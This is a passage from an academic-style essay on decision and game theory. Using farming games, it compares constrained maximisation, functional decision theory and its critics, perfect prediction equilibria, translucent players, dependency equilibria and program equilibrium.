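MacIntosh objects that the prisoner's preferences among the outcomes haven't changed. If she wants as little time in jail as possible, he asks, why should she stick to a resolution that keeps her there longer? McClennen answers that having preferences that vary with the context can be useful and therefore rational, though he acknowledges that most theorists have thought otherwise. People who reject the inference from a useful disposition to a rational act will also reject this inference from useful preferences to rational ones.

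Resolute choice alone also doesn't distinguish assurances from threats. If the second mover in the lane game adopted a threat because its expected value was 2.7 and then stuck to her plan, she would let the lane go. She needs a further principle, such as Gauthier's comparison with having made no commitment, to rule out adopting that plan.

### What the payoffs mean

Binmore objected in 1993 that Gauthier's treatment of the prisoner's dilemma contradicts the logic of game theory. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, thinks that Binmore is mistaken, and that the reply to him depends on what payoffs measure. Some theorists take payoffs to record what a player would choose in the game itself. On this view, anyone who cooperates did not have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so rational cooperation in one is impossible by definition.

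Sugden takes payoffs from the preferences that people show in decisions that involve no other player. Even if the second mover chooses 3 over 2 in every such decision, that doesn't settle whether she should return her neighbour's help. Gauthier can therefore say without contradiction that she should, but he still has to justify this.

Sugden finds a possible justification in "team reasoning", in which people ask what they should do together. Suppose a footballer can pass left or right, and a teammate has to run to meet the ball. They have a 10 per cent chance of scoring if both go left, an 11 per cent chance if both go right, and no chance if they go different ways. Clearly they should both go right, but the standard theory implies only that each should go right if the other is likely enough to. If each player instead asks which pair of moves is best for the team and then does his part, both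 will go right.

Gauthier rejected this approach to such games in 1975, but Sugden argues that constrained maximisation is closely related to it, because a constrained maximiser also does her part in a joint strategy that benefits everyone. On this interpretation, the two farming games differ because the farmers could sensibly plan together to help with both harvests, but not to leave the lane unmaintained, since once the first mover has stopped, both would be better off if the second mover maintained it. This difference doesn't depend on a comparison with having made no commitment.

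## What should an agent do when others can predict the choice?

Gauthier's farmer returns the help because of a commitment she made earlier. According to functional decision theory (FDT), she could have reason to return it even if she first thought about the matter after her neighbour had finished in her field. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, argue that an agent should ask which output of her decision procedure would have the best results, rather than which physical act would. The answers can differ when somebody has predicted her choice by working out how she reasons, because his forecast and her act then depend on the same procedure.

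### Choosing the output of a procedure

Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both results "subjunctively depend" on the function the calculators compute. They think of a good predictor as being like a second calculator, because its model of the agent gives the same answer as the agent does, apart from errors.

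For an FDT agent, a correlation between a choice and a bad outcome isn't enough reason to avoid the choice. Suppose a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smokers then get cancer more often, but the lesion doesn't model anyone's reasoning. An FDT agent who enjoys smoking therefore smokes, as a causal decision theorist would, while an agent who follows the standard version of evidential decision theory abstains.

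The calculation is like Pearl's version of the causal one, except that the agent intervenes on a variable that stands for the output of her procedure instead of on her act. She then updates everything that depends on that output. In Newcomb's problem this includes the prediction, so she gets the same figures as an evidential decision theorist and takes one box.

FDT and evidential decision theory differ once the agent has seen what the predictor did. An evidential decision theorist who sees that the box is full stops considering the possibility that it is empty. An FDT agent uses what she sees only to identify the question, which is what her decision procedure should output on seeing a full box. In answering it, she still counts the cases in which she would have seen an empty one.

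Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009 on the forum Less Wrong, has the same feature. An updateless agent chooses a policy, which is a rule that assigns an act to each situation she may face. She chooses the policy that looks best given the probabilities she had before she observed anything, and follows it whatever she then observes. Yudkowsky and Soares count Dai's proposal among the forerunners of FDT. They prefer a version of FDT that, like Dai's theory, ranks policies, but they mostly rank single acts in their paper because they think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

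### The hitchhiker and the blackmailer

In a case from Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay him $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. He can't make her pay, but he can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether she is lying. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

Once she is in the city, a causal decision theorist loses $1,000 by paying and nothing by walking away, so she walks away. An evidential decision theorist does the same. Either of them can foresee this in the desert, so a promise to pay would be a lie, and the driver would probably detect it. Either agent's expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

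An FDT agent standing at the cash machine compares two outputs of her procedure:

- If it outputs "pay", the driver takes her with probability 0.99 and wrongly leaves her behind with probability 0.01. Her expected payoff is 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990.
- If it outputs "don't pay", he leaves her behind with probability 0.99 and wrongly takes her with probability 0.01. Her expected payoff is 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000.

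So she pays. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, repeats the calculation for a driver who is right only 70 per cent of the time. Paying is then worth −$300,700 and not paying −$700,000. With these stakes, paying has the higher value whenever the driver is right more than about 50.03 per cent of the time.

In the second case, a blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it became public. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program herself once it is running, so she runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The program sends the agent a letter when it starts.

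A causal decision theorist who receives the blackmail letter pays, because paying loses her $1,000 and refusing loses her $1,000,000. The blackmailer ran the program because she could predict this. An FDT agent refuses. She reasons that if her procedure outputs "pay", she gets the letter and loses $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", a perfect predictor never runs the program and she loses nothing.

If the blackmailer is fallible, an FDT agent might receive a letter after all. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay with probability 0.0009. Refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, while paying costs $1,000 because payers always get the letter. The agent refuses even with the letter in her hand, although she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will now cost her $1,000,000. With an error rate of 0.11 per cent, refusing would cost $1,100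 on average and she would pay. (The paper prints this rate as 0.011 per cent, apparently by mistake.)

### What remains of free choice

FDT drops independence, because the agent lets the prediction vary with the option she is considering. Dropping independence isn't enough to make her pay the driver, since an evidential decision theorist also drops it and still refuses to pay.

Paying requires the agent to drop forward-looking evaluation as well. At the cash machine, she gives weight to dying in the desert, which she knows didn't happen. Gauthier also rejects forward-looking evaluation, but he bases the agent's reason on a disposition or commitment she had already formed when the other person decided. An FDT agent needs no such earlier decision.

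FDT keeps openness in the sense that no device or compulsion stops the agent from walking away from the cash machine. Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the objection that she can't really choose between outputs because a function has only one possible output for a given input. They reply that a causal decision theorist in a deterministic world faces the same problem, since only one act is physically possible for her and she still has to imagine several to choose well.

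### FDT on the two farms

The hitchhiker ranks her outcomes in the same order as the second mover in the harvest game. Getting the benefit without paying is best, getting it and paying is second, and not getting it is worst. The blackmail victim ranks her outcomes in the same order as the second mover in the lane game. Suppose the first mover predicts accurately. In the harvest game, the second mover then gets 2 if her procedure outputs "return the help" and 0 if it doesn't, so she returns it. In the lane game, the second mover gets 3 if her procedure outputs "refuse" and 2 if it outputs "maintain", so she would refuse.

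Now suppose the first mover acts on a forecast that is right only some of the time, and equally often for either policy. These are the second mover's expected payoffs.

| Accuracy | Harvest: returns the help | Harvest: does not return it | Lane: refuses | Lane: maintains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

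With 70 per cent accuracy, refusing is no longer the better policy. Refusing is worth 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.1, and maintaining the lane is worth 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.3. An FDT agent would therefore maintain the lane, although she would still return the help in the harvest game. Refusing is better in the lane game only if the accuracy is above 75 per cent, and returning the help is better in the harvest game only if it is above 60 per cent.

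The result for the lane game depends on which mistakes the neighbour makes. Giving in is worth more if the neighbour sometimes mistakes a farmer who would give in for one who would refuse, because she then gets 3. In their blackmail calculation, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the predictor never makes that mistake. If the neighbour never made it either, giving in would be worth exactly 2, and refusing would be slightly better at 2.1.

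The 70 per cent figure also has to take into account everything the neighbour knows about her, including that she follows FDT. If he could deduce her choice from the theory, he would predict it accurately, and she would do better to refuse. The calculation also assumes that he simply responds to his forecast and has no policy of his own, such as stopping whatever he expects her to do.

### Commitment without a device

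In the lane game, a causal decision theorist needs something like the penalty of 2.5 described earlier, and someone reliable to collect it, to get a payoff of 3. An FDT agent gets the same payoff without the penalty if her neighbour predicts her accurately. Topper calls this "costless commitment". The agent does what she would have wanted to bind herself to do, without paying for a device or needing an opportunity to set one up. Topper acknowledges that the commitment works only as well as the other side predicts.

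He also compares it to reputation, but a reputation of the kind Kreps and Wilson describe has no value in the last round of a game. If other people can partly see how an agent makes decisions, she can lose their trust in the present round because she is willing to break her word, even in a game she plays only once.

Topper tests FDT in simulated populations. A typical population has 10,000 agents, who play 100 rounds of a game in random pairs. Then 1 per cent of them reproduce, 1 per cent die and another 0.1 per cent switch to a random type. High earners are more likely to reproduce, and low earners are more likely to die. The first game is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1.

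The population begins with equal numbers of FDT agents, agents that always cooperate, and agents that always defect. The last group represents causal decision theorists. Before playing, each agent receives a signal of its opponent's type that is right 90 per cent of the time.

With these numbers, an FDT agent should cooperate with anyone who looks like another FDT agent and defect against everyone else. If FDT agents do this, they average about 6.8 per game in the first generation, compared with 6.1 for Defectors and 3.1 for Cooperators. Even if the Cooperators died out, FDT agents would still outscore Defectors as long as FDT agents made up more than about 6 per cent of the population.

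This advantage comes from recognising one's own kind and cooperating with them. Gauthier's constrained maximisers would earn as much under the same rules if they cooperated with each other and defected against the rest. The simulation therefore supports the claim that such a disposition can spread, which many causal decision theorists already accept. It doesn't test whether cooperating is rational at the moment of choice.

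### Acts that the agent knows will harm her

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, makes the blackmail case more extreme in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his version, you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you are sure nothing similar will ever happen to you again. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well but not infallibly. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses to pay as long as the chance that a refuser gets blackmailed by mistake is below one in a million. Schwarz calls refusing insane. People who don't pay are less likely to be blackmailed, but you are already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

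William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, gives a starker example called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box. The right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box because she predicted you would take the right one. If she had predicted you would take the left one, she would have put nothing in it. She made her prediction by simulating you, and her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn anything from what you do.

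FDT recommends the left box. If your procedure outputs "left", the simulation almost certainly did too, in which case the left box is empty and free. Even if you value your life at a trillion dollars, a one in a trillion trillion chance of losing it has an expected cost of only a trillionth of a dollar, far less than $100. But you can see the bomb, and MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what each option will bring should take the one with the highest utility.

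Defenders of FDT reply that, by stipulation, the prediction in this case almost always matches the choice, and that critics ignore this when they judge the choice. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* takes this view, on which someone who faces the bomb and takes the left box is like a gambler who made an excellent bet and lost at odds of a trillion trillion to one. Critics can answer that a gambler can't withdraw a bet after losing it, but this agent can still take the right box.

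One reply, quoted in the discussion below Schwarz's post, is that you can't be sure you are the real agent. You might be a hypothetical version of yourself whom the predictor is considering, in which case your choice would determine what happens to the real one. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical.

Guaranteed Payoffs is forward-looking evaluation applied to cases of certainty, so it can't persuade someone who has already rejected forward-looking evaluation. It also rules out paying the driver, since the agent in the city is certain that paying will just cost her $1,000. Anyone who thinks she should pay needs a different objection to taking the bomb. Gauthier's later theory suggests one, which is that the hitchhiker is alive because she was ready to pay, while the person who takes the bomb has gained nothing from her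 policy. The same is true of someone who refuses to maintain the lane after a failed threat. FDT distinguishes these cases only by the odds and the stakes.

### Which agents do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares rely most on the claim that FDT agents end up with more utility. Schwarz replies that if a causal decision theorist and an FDT agent have both received the blackmailer's letter, the causal decision theorist does better. He accepts that FDT agents do better on average across a population, because they receive fewer letters, but he doesn't think this shows which choice is right.

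Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem, not on which theory leads her to do so. They admit they have no formal definition of fairness. Schwarz objects that a causal decision theorist wouldn't call Newcomb's problem fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box.

Schwarz adds a case in which he thinks agents who follow functional decision theory (FDT) do worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, though he would still rather be miserable than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, his father would probably not have had him, so FDT recommends having them. A causal decision theorist would have no children and would live a better life. A commenter objected that each father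 in the line would need a father who had made the same choice, which makes the story incoherent if everyone is perfectly predictable. Schwarz replied that the connection between father and son only has to be probable.

### If the procedure had a different output

An FDT agent has to suppose something logically impossible when she evaluates an option her procedure doesn't output. If the procedure outputs "refuse" in the lane game, that output is a matter of logic, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336. To evaluate maintaining the lane, she has to ask what would be true if the procedure output "maintain". Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of such suppositions, and they regard this as FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. Their formula requires a diagram of everything that depends on the output, and they don't know how an agent could derive one from evidence.

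Schwarz points out that in mathematics, anything follows from a false assumption. On that model, if the farmer's procedure had a different output, her neighbour would both stop and carry on. Schwarz also asks whether an agent may hold fixed what FDT recommends in other problems while she imagines a different recommendation in this one. If she may not, she could choose an act here because of the benefits of a different act in another problem.

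Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason sensibly about unproved conjectures, even though each conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. They add that the agent only needs to answer narrow questions about how someone would have predicted her, which people already do fairly well.

Schwarz suggests a simpler supposition, that the agent is the kind of agent who makes this choice. This is possible, since some agents do. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar idea, in which the agent imagines using a different procedure. They object that she would also have to imagine that people who modelled her actual procedure had predicted the different procedure's output, which brings back the impossible supposition. But their objection seems to assume that she must hold fixed which procedure she actually follows, and Schwarz found no explanation of that assumption in their paper.

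MacAskill argues that the problem affects even the cases that are supposed to motivate FDT. A predictor may just know that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, without ever having modelled the agent's reasoning. Under FDT, the match between choice and prediction would then naturally count as a mere correlation, like the one between smoking and cancer, and the theory would recommend taking both boxes.

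The same problem arises in the lane game. If the neighbour predicts the second mover's choice by working out how she reasons, FDT can recommend refusing. If he predicts just as accurately from where she grew up, it recommends maintaining the lane. There are many methods between these two, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny change in method should reverse what she ought to do.

He also doubts that there is always a fact about which procedure a physical system follows. A foreign calculator might show the same digits as ours but put a minus sign only on the answers that ours shows without one. It could be computing something different, or the same thing in a country where the sign has the opposite meaning. If the same is true of people and predictors, whether FDT applies depends on how we choose to interpret them.

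### What to do, or what to commit to?

These objections have led some readers to think that FDT shows what an agent should commit to in advance, while CDT shows what she should do when the time comes. Schwarz says that the comparisons that favour FDT show which rule an engineer should build into an agent. MacAskill similarly complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear whether they are judging acts, agents or decision procedures. The best procedure could sometimes lead to the wrong act, much as Parfit thought that a rational disposition could lead to irrational acts.

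On this interpretation, a causal decision theorist can accept nearly all of FDT's arithmetic. Suppose the second mover in the lane game can bind herself before her neighbour makes his forecast. Binding herself would causally influence the forecast, so she would use the same figures in the table above. At 90 per cent accuracy, a commitment to refuse is worth 2.7 and remaining free is worth 2.1, so she should be willing to give up as much as 0.6 to make the commitment. At 70 per cent, remaining free is worth more, so she shouldn't bind herself even if she could do so without giving anything up.

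Schwarz suggests building agents who follow CDT but care about other people and have some pride. A proud agent may choose to be exposed rather than pay a blackmailer, and twins who care about each other as much as about themselves will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. These agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations almost never arise in a world like ours. His solution works by changing the payoffs, so it doesn't help the farmer whose payoffs already include all her feelings.

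Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it should also be rational to act predictably as though you had. They also think it counts against CDT that the theory advises people to stop following it, if they can, in future problems with predictors. Some causal decision theorists accept that advice and see nothing wrong with it.

CDT and FDT still differ when the agent can't bind herself in time. A causal decision theorist in the desert who can't make her promise binding will probably die there. Or suppose the neighbour in the lane game accurately predicted last winter what the second mover would do, and she first hears of his plans in spring. Under CDT, binding herself to refuse is now pointless because it can't affect his prediction. Under FDT, she should still refuse if he stops.

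## What becomes of equilibrium when no one can deviate alone?

Functional decision theory is a guide for a single agent whose choice somebody has predicted. If all the players in a game expect to be predicted, Nash's test no longer suits them, because it measures what one player would gain by switching strategy while the others keep theirs. Several theorists have tried to work out what an equilibrium would be for such players.

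### Superrationality

Douglas Hofstadter proposed an early answer in *Scientific American* in 1983. Suppose the two players in a prisoner's dilemma are perfectly rational and know this about each other. If reasoning leads to one correct answer, both will find it, so either both cooperate or both defect. With the payoffs used earlier, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so the correct answer must be to cooperate. Hofstadter called players who reason like this superrational.

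The two choices match without telepathy because both players apply the same logic to the same assumptions, much as two calculators give the same answer to a sum (Fourny, 2017, *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*).

Hofstadter's method works only in symmetric games, where the players have the same options and payoffs. The two farmers' game isn't symmetric, because one decides whether to help and the other decides whether to return the help. Knowing that they reason alike therefore doesn't tell them which act of one corresponds to which act of the other.

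### Projected time and strong free choice

The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy suggested how to extend the idea to players who move in turn. A player normally reasons in what Dupuy calls "occurring time", taking the past as fixed and comparing possible futures. In "projected time", she reasons as though the others had foreseen whatever she does. If she were going to act differently, they would have foreseen that instead and might have acted differently themselves. She denies that the past would have been the same whatever she did, but she doesn't think that she can change it.

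That claim is the independence assumption, which Fourny calls strong free choice. In its general form, the assumption is that a decision can be correlated only with things it could have caused.

He replaces it with two other assumptions. The first is that the players know each other's choices in every possible world. A player could still have chosen differently, but the others would have expected it. The second is that the players are rational in every possible world, including those where somebody chooses differently.

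In Newcomb's problem these assumptions lead to one-boxing and give the same figures as evidential decision theory. The two approaches differ once a player has seen what the others did. An evidential decision theorist considers only possibilities that fit what she knows, but Fourny allows "if I had acted differently" to refer to a world that contradicts what the player knows. The second mover in the harvest game can watch her neighbour finish in her field and still reason that he would have stayed at home if she were going to let him down. Like the FDT agent at the cash machine, she has given up forward-looking evaluation as well as independence.

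### An outcome that survives its own prediction

Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, turn projected time into an algorithm. It looks for an outcome that the players would still bring about if they all knew it in advance. The algorithm starts at the first move and deletes outcomes by two principles:

- **Preemption.** Suppose everyone expects a certain outcome. If the player whose turn it is has another move whose remaining outcomes are all better for him, he will make that move instead. The expected outcome then won't happen, so nobody could have correctly predicted it. Delete it.
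- **Rational choice.** If all the remaining outcomes of one move are better for him than all the remaining outcomes of his other moves, he makes that move. Delete the outcomes of the others.

The algorithm deletes outcomes permanently, and each deletion can make another one possible. In one of the paper's examples, the first player can get −1 or 1 by moving left, and 0, 2, 3, 4 or 5 by moving right. Moving right guarantees him at least 0, which rules out −1. Moving left now guarantees him 1, which rules out 0. Every remaining outcome on the right is better than 1, so he moves right. The algorithm then repeats the procedure for the next player, until one outcome is left.

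Fourny and colleagues prove that exactly one outcome survives in any finite game where everyone sees all earlier moves, nothing depends on chance and no player is indifferent between two outcomes. They also prove that this outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another.

In Aumann's centipede game, under backward induction, Ann stops at once and gets 2, while Bob gets 1. Under the new algorithm, both pass every time. Ann can get 2 by stopping at move 1, which rules out the outcome where Bob stops at move 2 and she gets 1. All the other outcomes of passing give her at least 3, so she passes, and Bob has to pass too. At move 3, Ann could get 4 by stopping, which rules out the outcome where Bob stops at move 4 and she gets 3. So they both pass again, and Ann gets 6 and Bob gets 5.

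### The two farms under perfect prediction

Both farming games meet the conditions of the theorem, and the algorithm goes through the same steps in each.

| Step | Harvest game | Lane game |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption by the first mover | Staying at home gives him 1, which rules out helping for nothing (0) | Continuing gives him 2, which rules out stopping and losing the lane (0) |
| Rational choice by the first mover | Helping can now only give him 3, so he helps | Stopping can now only give him 3, so he stops |
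| What is left for the second mover | Returning the help | Maintaining the lane alone |
| Payoffs (first mover's first) | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |

The assurance therefore works and the threat fails. Gauthier's later theory gives the same two verdicts, but based on the second mover's payoffs, which the algorithm doesn't use in these two games. The algorithm gives the same result in both games because the first mover ranks his three outcomes in the same order.

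This is easier to see in a quicker version of the algorithm, also from Fourny and colleagues. The player whose turn it is moves towards his favourite remaining outcome. The algorithm then deletes every outcome on that side that he likes less than the best outcome elsewhere, so later players can't choose it. Moving first is a great advantage under these rules.

Even a commitment device can't overcome this advantage. Suppose the second mover in the lane game has set up the penalty of 2.5 described earlier, which makes her threat credible on the orthodox account. Her neighbour's payoffs haven't changed, so the algorithm again rules out her refusal, he stops, and she maintains the lane at a loss.

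Fourny and colleagues examine all 18 games with this shape, where one player can end the game or let the other choose between two outcomes. Their solution differs from the subgame-perfect one in three. In one of these, the harvest game, both farmers do better than under subgame perfection. In the other two, including the lane game with the penalty, the second mover does worse.

FDT gives a different verdict on the original lane game if the neighbour predicts accurately. An FDT agent refuses because the neighbour carries on when he foresees a refusal. Under perfect prediction, the same fact counts against refusing, because a refusal after the neighbour has stopped would be a contradiction.

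The two theories also differ in that FDT can assess the policy "refuse if he stops" even when he never stops, whereas a perfect prediction equilibrium is a single path through the game and contains no plans for points off that path. A successful threat is a plan for a point that is never reached, so a perfect prediction equilibrium cannot represent one.

### Simultaneous choices

Fourny extends the approach to players who choose without seeing each other's choice, and calls the result the perfectly transparent equilibrium. To find it, one repeatedly works out the highest payoff each player can guarantee herself, counting only the outcomes that remain, and deletes every outcome that gives any player less than her guarantee.

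In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee 1 by defecting, so the two outcomes in which somebody gets 0 are eliminated first. Cooperating can now only lead to 2, so each player's guarantee rises to 2. This eliminates mutual defection and leaves mutual cooperation, which is Hofstadter's answer, derived here without using symmetry.

When the payoffs have no ties, a game has at most one equilibrium of this kind. If it exists, it is Pareto optimal. Fourny tested about 205 million random two-player games with three options per player, and about two thirds had such an equilibrium.

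Suppose that in the farming games each farmer writes down a strategy in a separate room, and that tiny changes to the payoffs remove the ties. In the harvest game, the procedure still leads to help given and returned. In the lane game, the first mover can guarantee himself 2 by continuing, and the second mover can guarantee herself 2 by planning to maintain the lane, so the procedure eliminates the outcome in which both get 0. With that outcome gone, he is sure of 3 if he stops, and she is sure of 3 if she plans to refuse. No outcome gives both of them 3, so the procedure eliminates every outcome. The verdict against the threat therefore depends on the first mover choosing first, while the verdict in favour of the assurance doesn't.

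Fourny later combined the two procedures to cover games in which players see some earlier moves but not others. The combined version also has at most one solution when there are no ties.

### Does the dependence need a cause?

This assumes that if her choice had been different, other people's choices would have been different too, even though hers doesn't affect them. Fourny, following Dupuy, argues that this is possible because two events can depend on each other without either causing the other. His example is a pair of entangled particles. If a measurement on one had come out differently, the measurement on the other would have too, although no influence passes between them.

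The example doesn't support his argument enough. A physicist chooses what to measure but not the result, and her choice doesn't change the odds of any result at the other end. A player's act is more like the choice of measurement than like the result.

Fourny also accepts that the description of Newcomb's problem doesn't settle whether the prediction would have matched a different choice, and he considers one-boxers and two-boxers equally rational. On that view, the theory describes people who already assume the prediction would have matched, and gives nobody else a reason to assume it. Fourny and colleagues add that the prediction doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the players believe it is. But a false belief can leave a player worse off. In the harvest game, a first mover who helps because he thinks his neighbour reasons this way gets 0 instead of 1 if she follows CDT.

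Other theories avoid the problem by identifying a cause.

### Players who might give themselves away

Halpern and Pass's translucent players believe that a change of mind may leak and affect what others do. In an example from *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small gain and being sued a large loss. Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, which may leak it. If the gain is 1, the loss is 20, and the other firm would sue on learning of the plan, a firm does better not to sue whenever it thinks a leak is more than 5 per cent likely.

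Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, give a general condition for the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b, where b is greater than c. The player intends to cooperate and thinks the other will cooperate with probability β. She also thinks that if she decides to defect, the other player will notice with probability α and defect too. Cooperating is then worth βb − c to her, and defecting is worth (1 − α)βb. She does at least as well by cooperating if

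αβb ≥ c

The prisoner's dilemma used earlier has b = 2 and c = 1, with 1 added to every payoff, so αβ must be at least one half for her to cooperate. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.9, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.72, so she cooperates. If α falls to 0.5, defecting is worth 1.9, so she defects. If α were 0.4, roughly the detection rate in the experiment by Frank, Gilovich and Regan, she would defect even if she were otherwise certain that her partner would cooperate.

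A causal decision theorist can accept all of this, because the other player's reaction is a consequence of her change of mind. She only has to drop the usual assumption that his strategy stays fixed when hers changes. But her change of mind has to leak to him before he acts. Suppose that the second mover in the harvest game plans to return her neighbour's help, and that he would notice a change of plan with probability α and stay at home. Keeping to the plan is worth 2 and changing it is worth 3(1 − α), so beforehand she should keep to it if α is at least one third. Once he has helped, her decision can no longer affect whether he helps, and she gets 3 by not returning it.

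It is also unclear why translucency should matter in laboratory games, where people often play strangers over a computer and cannot give themselves away. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring beliefs from everyday life, where they often do give themselves away. They mention experiments in which pictures of watching eyes made people more generous and less likely to drop litter. If they are right, people in the laboratory cooperate because of a belief that is false there.

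Translucency alone rules out very little. If players can hold any belief about how others would react, a strategy is irrational only if its best possible payoff is below the worst possible payoff of some other strategy. Halpern and Pass prove that repeatedly removing such strategies leaves exactly those consistent with a suitable form of common belief in rationality. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating can bring as much as 2 and defecting as little as 1, so both strategies survive. Fourny's conclusions are stronger partly because he assumes that a player who acted differently would still be rational. Halpern and Pass assume this only about the other players.

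### Choices with a common cause

In Wolfgang Spohn's "dependency equilibria," each player's beliefs about what the other will do can depend on her own act. Each player's act has the highest expected payoff given those beliefs, and both players' beliefs fit a single joint probability distribution over their acts.

Suppose Ann is certain that Bob will cooperate if she does, and thinks he will cooperate with probability y if she defects. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is worth 2 to her and defecting is worth 3y + (1 − y) = 1 + 2y, so she cooperates if y is at most one half. If Bob's beliefs are similar, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium if each thinks the other is at most 50 per cent likely to cooperate in response to cooperation. Spohn's theory therefore permits cooperation but doesn't require it.

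Spohn traces the correlation between the players' acts to common causes of their decisions, such as a shared way of thinking. He doesn't think that one player's act influences the other's. Unlike an agent who follows the interventionist version of CDT, Spohn's agent takes the causes of her own decision into account when she compares her options. Her beliefs about the other players also vary with the act she is considering, unlike in Aumann's correlated equilibrium.

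A common cause explains why the acts are correlated, but a causal decision theorist will say that it doesn't justify cooperating. In the smoking example, the lesion is a common cause of smoking and cancer, and hardly anyone thinks it is a reason not to smoke. Spohn's argument is stronger if the common cause works through the reasoning Ann is doing now, because she then can't easily suppose a different conclusion while keeping that reasoning fixed. It is weaker if she and Bob merely had similar upbringings.

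### When prediction can fail

Models with translucent players and dependency equilibria both allow for uncertain predictions, but Fourny's equilibria don't. Fourny's equilibria use only the order in which players rank outcomes, so it makes no difference whether a player prefers one outcome to another by 1 or by 1,000.

Suppose that the first mover in the harvest game gets 1 by staying at home, 1.01 if his help is returned and −1,000 if it isn't. If he follows the algorithm, he still helps. But he should help only if the chance that she won't return his help is below about one in 100,000.

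Fourny loosely conjectures that there is a sudden break between complete transparency and anything short of it. In the lane game, better prediction doesn't make FDT and the perfect prediction equilibrium agree. An FDT agent gains more from refusing as her neighbour's predictions become more accurate, but at 100 per cent accuracy the perfect prediction equilibrium has her maintain the lane.

### An act that would have prevented the choice

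When the second mover in the harvest game considers not helping her neighbour in return, she is supposed to think that he would have foreseen this and stayed at home. But then she would have received no help and had no choice to make. Fourny and colleagues compare this to the story of a time traveller who kills his own grandfather and so is never born. They look for the one course of events that doesn't undermine itself in this way, rather than concluding that prediction is impossible.

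One might object that the algorithm contradicts itself, because it uses the possibility of staying at home to rule out unreturned help and then rules out staying at home as well. The reply is that it does not, because "If he expected to get nothing back, he would stay at home" can be true even if he never expects that and never stays at home.

This reply is sound, but it leaves out what will happen if the second mover keeps the day to herself anyway. Fourny says that ruling out a strategy doesn't take away a player's free will, and that choosing it would show that she was irrational or had failed to act on what she knew. So openness still holds, and she can keep the day to herself. Her neighbour has already done the work and it won't be undone, so a causal decision theorist will say that she gets 3 and that the theory's assumptions were false.

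In the harvest game, a defender can at least reply that people who reason in projected time end up with 2, while people known to follow CDT end up with 0. That reply isn't available in the lane game with the penalty. If the second mover treats her neighbour's decision to stop as fixed, she gets 0 by refusing and −0.5 by maintaining the lane. If she supposes that he would have foreseen a refusal, she gets 3 by refusing. Refusing is better on both suppositions, yet the algorithm has her maintain the lane.

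## Does choosing earlier end the struggle over threats?

Suppose that before the season starts, each farmer writes instructions for a machine to carry out, and the machine can read the other farmer's instructions before it acts. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games of this kind, in which players submit computer programs instead of acting themselves. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to a 1988 article by Howard. The farmers still choose freely, but they do so before anybody has helped, stopped or refused, and they can't reconsider afterwards.

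### Programs that read each other

A program can include an instruction to compare its own text with another program's. Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other player's program is an exact copy of it, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If only one does, it defects, and the other player gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so the two copies form a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium.

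All three parts of the free choice assumption hold when the players choose their programs. Each player can submit any program, considers only the consequences of submitting it, and treats the other player's program as fixed. The other program's action can still vary, because it depends on what that program reads. A causal decision theorist can therefore submit the copy-checking program. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, makes this point against people who think this cooperation requires a theory like FDT.

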